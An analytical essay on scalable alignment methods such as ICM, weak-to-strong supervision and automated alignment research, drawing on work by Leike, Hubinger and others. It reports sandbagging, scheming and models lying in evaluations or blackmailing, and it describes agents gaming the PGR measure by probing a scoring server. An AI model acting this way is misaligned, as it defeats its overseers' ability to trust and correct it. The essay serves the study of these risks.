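### Expert opinion and the truth

In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he hoped work on generalization would give researchers access to a model's own best beliefs, not just to what its human raters think is true. His team had not yet shown that it could. He also said that researchers who read beliefs from a model's internals would not know whether they had found the best belief the model could produce or "just the belief of somebody smart the model is modeling".

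ICM has the same problem, because its score favours the labels the model predicts most easily. If human experts share a mistake, those labels could repeat it.

How likely this is depends on what a model learns in pretraining. A commenter on a forum post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that pretraining text contains correct answers from many experts, so a prompt or some fine-tuning can get a model to answer as they would. The commenter added that the text contains no such answers from superhuman authors, so there may be nothing comparable to elicit from a superhuman model.

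The blog-post task is a partial counterexample. The model guessed authors' gender about 20 percentage points more accurately than people did, so it had learned patterns that people don't notice. But that task had no popular wrong answer that the model could have learned instead. When experts share a mistake, it appears throughout the pretraining text, and the correct answer may not appear at all.

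### A model that holds back

ICM doesn't protect against *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, because the model writes the labels itself. A model that set out to mislead its developers could produce wrong labels that were still predictable and free of contradictions.

Using a pretrained model makes this less likely. Burns and colleagues assumed in 2023 that such models would have no long-term goals. Hubinger (2025) largely agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, arguing that training purely on prediction produces a predictor rather than an agent. Early in 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would cause a catastrophic problem at 5–10%, and he has since lowered it to 1–5%.

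He worries much more about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps a model succeed. Enough of this training could produce a model with lasting goals of its own, which would give it a reason to behave well in training so that its developers don't change those goals. In 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most serious of the threats he lists, although developers had done little training of this kind when he wrote.

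ICM is safest to run on a pretrained model, but that model may lack the abilities developers most want to supervise. The model has those abilities after reinforcement learning, but it also has whatever habits and goals that training left in it.

Weak supervision may help with sandbagging. In experiments from *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), it could reliably bring out the abilities of models that researchers had trained to underperform, provided the models could not tell training from deployment.

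### Joining ICM to a written constitution

Wen and colleagues don't propose to align a model by ICM alone. They suggest using it to improve *constitutional AI*, an Anthropic method in which a model judges replies against a list of written principles, the constitution. The steps would be:

1. People write the constitution.
2. The pretrained model labels pairs of replies according to which one follows the constitution better, with ICM searching for the labels that fit together best.
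3. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
4. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its replies.
5. People check that the model interprets the constitution as they meant it.

The middle three steps need no human labels and follow the procedure Wen and colleagues used to train their chat assistants. Writing the constitution and checking the interpretation still depend on human judgement, so human ability limits the checking, though no longer the labelling. Each pair gets a single label, so when two principles conflict, the model's label implicitly ranks one above the other.

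Checking has the advantage of taking far less work than labelling. Experts who could never label thousands of comparisons might spend an hour on each of a few hundred. But a sample that small will probably include only the common misreadings. If the model misapplies a principle in one comparison out of every 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such mistake. Even if the sample includes one, the experts have to recognise it, and they can't be trusted to do that on superhuman work.

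Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight for this step, so that AI assistance improves the experts' judgement. In the interview with Filan, Leike described combining the two approaches by training one model through generalization from easy tasks and another through scalable oversight, then having the models check each other's answers. People would examine the answers on which the models disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because two models with similar pretraining can make the same mistake.

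Wen has objected in forum comments that critics conflate elicitation with scalable oversight, and that elicitation methods can scale to superhuman models whether or not oversight does. That is a fair defence of ICM as an elicitation method. But the proposal for aligning a model also includes the checking step, so it depends on both elicitation and oversight scaling.

### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

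In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike explained why alignment increasingly looked solvable to him. A year earlier, he had been nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying in evaluations. But over six months of 2025, Anthropic's newer models did much better in *automated auditing*, the kind of test that Petri runs. Simple measures were enough to achieve this. For example, some new training data almost eliminated blackmail and other harmful acts by models working as agents.

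Leike still planned, as he had in 2023, for people to align a model that can do alignment research, and for that model and its successors to align superintelligence. He considers the first step manageable because alignment is the researchers' own field, so they can read and understand the model's work. Weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation suit this plan because researchers can measure progress on them with performance gap recovered (PGR).

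He also conceded that developers were still working "on easy mode", since they could read and understand what their models wrote. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress, and he could only guess why. PGR doesn't remove this difficulty, because calculating it requires golden labels.

Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but thinks we can infer little from this about the hard problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where nobody has the right answers to check against. The misbehaviour researchers have found so far was easy to detect, because the models wrote out their bad intentions or fell for invented scenarios. He wants oversight that can scale without supervision, which is close to what Wen and colleagues are trying to build. He also supports automating alignment research, but thinks people must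 keep working on the hard problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they are automating or whether the results are any good.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has left AI safety work because he thinks current methods will be enough, replied that developers never have to supervise a model much smarter than their tools. He argued that each aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor. He cited an experiment in which people working with an AI assistant answered questions better than the people or the assistant did alone. Other commenters thought this worked because people and the AI models of the time knew different things, and one had done follow-up work that also suggested this. If they are right, the benefit should shrink once models are better than people at everything.

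Hubinger accepts that having each model supervise the next is the main hope, but thinks each step will be harder than the last because progress is exponential and the gap between successive models keeps growing. Another commenter pointed out that the gap looks constant on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rise in a straight line over time. The size of the gap matters for weak-to-strong supervision because, in 2023 chess experiments, student models recovered less of the performance gap the further they were ahead of their supervisor. But neither measure shows how much harder it is to oversee a model one step ahead, and the argument depends on that.

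Hubinger also worries that a misaligned model in the middle of the chain could align its successor to itself, even if it lacked the power to take over. In Transformer's article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research said that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. But he added, "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down."

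### Research that people cannot check

Bowkis and colleagues argue that Leike's plan could fail even if no model in the chain is trying to deceive anyone. At each step, researchers must estimate the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, because they can't safely give the model a chance to cause a disaster and see what it does.

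The errors could do the most damage when this evidence is combined. As an invented example, suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion if the model were scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about a scheming model is about one in ten million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model, with the same training, are more likely than separate human teams to share such assumptions.

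AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers won't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They expect the problem to get worse once agents invent their own measures. People chose PGR, but if an agent devised a measure with a hidden flaw, all the later research that optimized for it would inherit the flaw.

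The April experiment shows that even a simple measure can be hard to protect. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, which let it skip the weak supervisor. On coding, agents wrote and ran tests to see which solutions worked. Some also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

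The researchers could still understand everything the agents proposed, in much less time than inventing the methods would have taken. But they expect this to change if agents optimize only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. A method could have a high PGR without anyone understanding it, and people then couldn't tell whether it worked for a reason that also applies to superhuman models.

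Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could do much of this work, and some of it would improve the tools for judging more conceptual research. Leike similarly suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the interesting ones many times. Replication catches flukes and coding errors, but not a false assumption that every replication shares.

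In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute adds a reason why this problem is worse for alignment than for making models more capable. Developers can train an AI system to make money by giving it a pretend trading account, then a real one, and seeing how much it earns. If it fails, they lose money and can try again. The equivalent test of a superintelligence's alignment is to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. One reader replied that progress has been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between releases, so a serious failure might show up first in a milder form. That would help only if developers could see the milder failure.

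### Proofs, and tasks without a checker

AI systems now solve open mathematical problems, so superhuman performance is no longer entirely hypothetical. Supervision works well in mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. A program called a *proof assistant* can verify every step of a formal proof, even one that no mathematician could have found, so the training signal stays accurate however far the model surpasses its developers. Wen and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as a standard way to overcome the limits of human supervision, but note that such rewards are unavailable for most tasks.

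Success in mathematics therefore shows that models can exceed human ability when something reliable checks their work, but not that developers can get trustworthy work without such a check, which is the aim of ICM and weak-to-strong supervision. Even with a proof assistant, someone has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended, though this is usually manageable in mathematics. No program can settle whether a model's answers on an honesty test predict how it will behave with real power, and that question is much harder for people to judge.

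Researchers can still use tasks with a checker to test methods that work without one. They could hide the proof assistant's verdicts, ask ICM or a weakly supervised model to judge informal proofs that are too hard for people to check, and compare the judgements with the verdicts. Wen has suggested similar tests on other superhuman tasks whose answers can be obtained, such as predicting research results. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research projects that are too recent for a model to have seen in training, or tasks that only experts can judge.

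Tests like these would be a large improvement on guessing a blogger's gender, and a method that failed them would not deserve trust on anything harder. Passing them would be weaker evidence that a method works on harder problems. Correctness is probably among the most salient features of a proof, whereas the safety and honesty of an answer compete for salience with what people like to hear. Canavan and colleagues stress-tested methods and found none that was reliable when a more salient feature competed with the right one.
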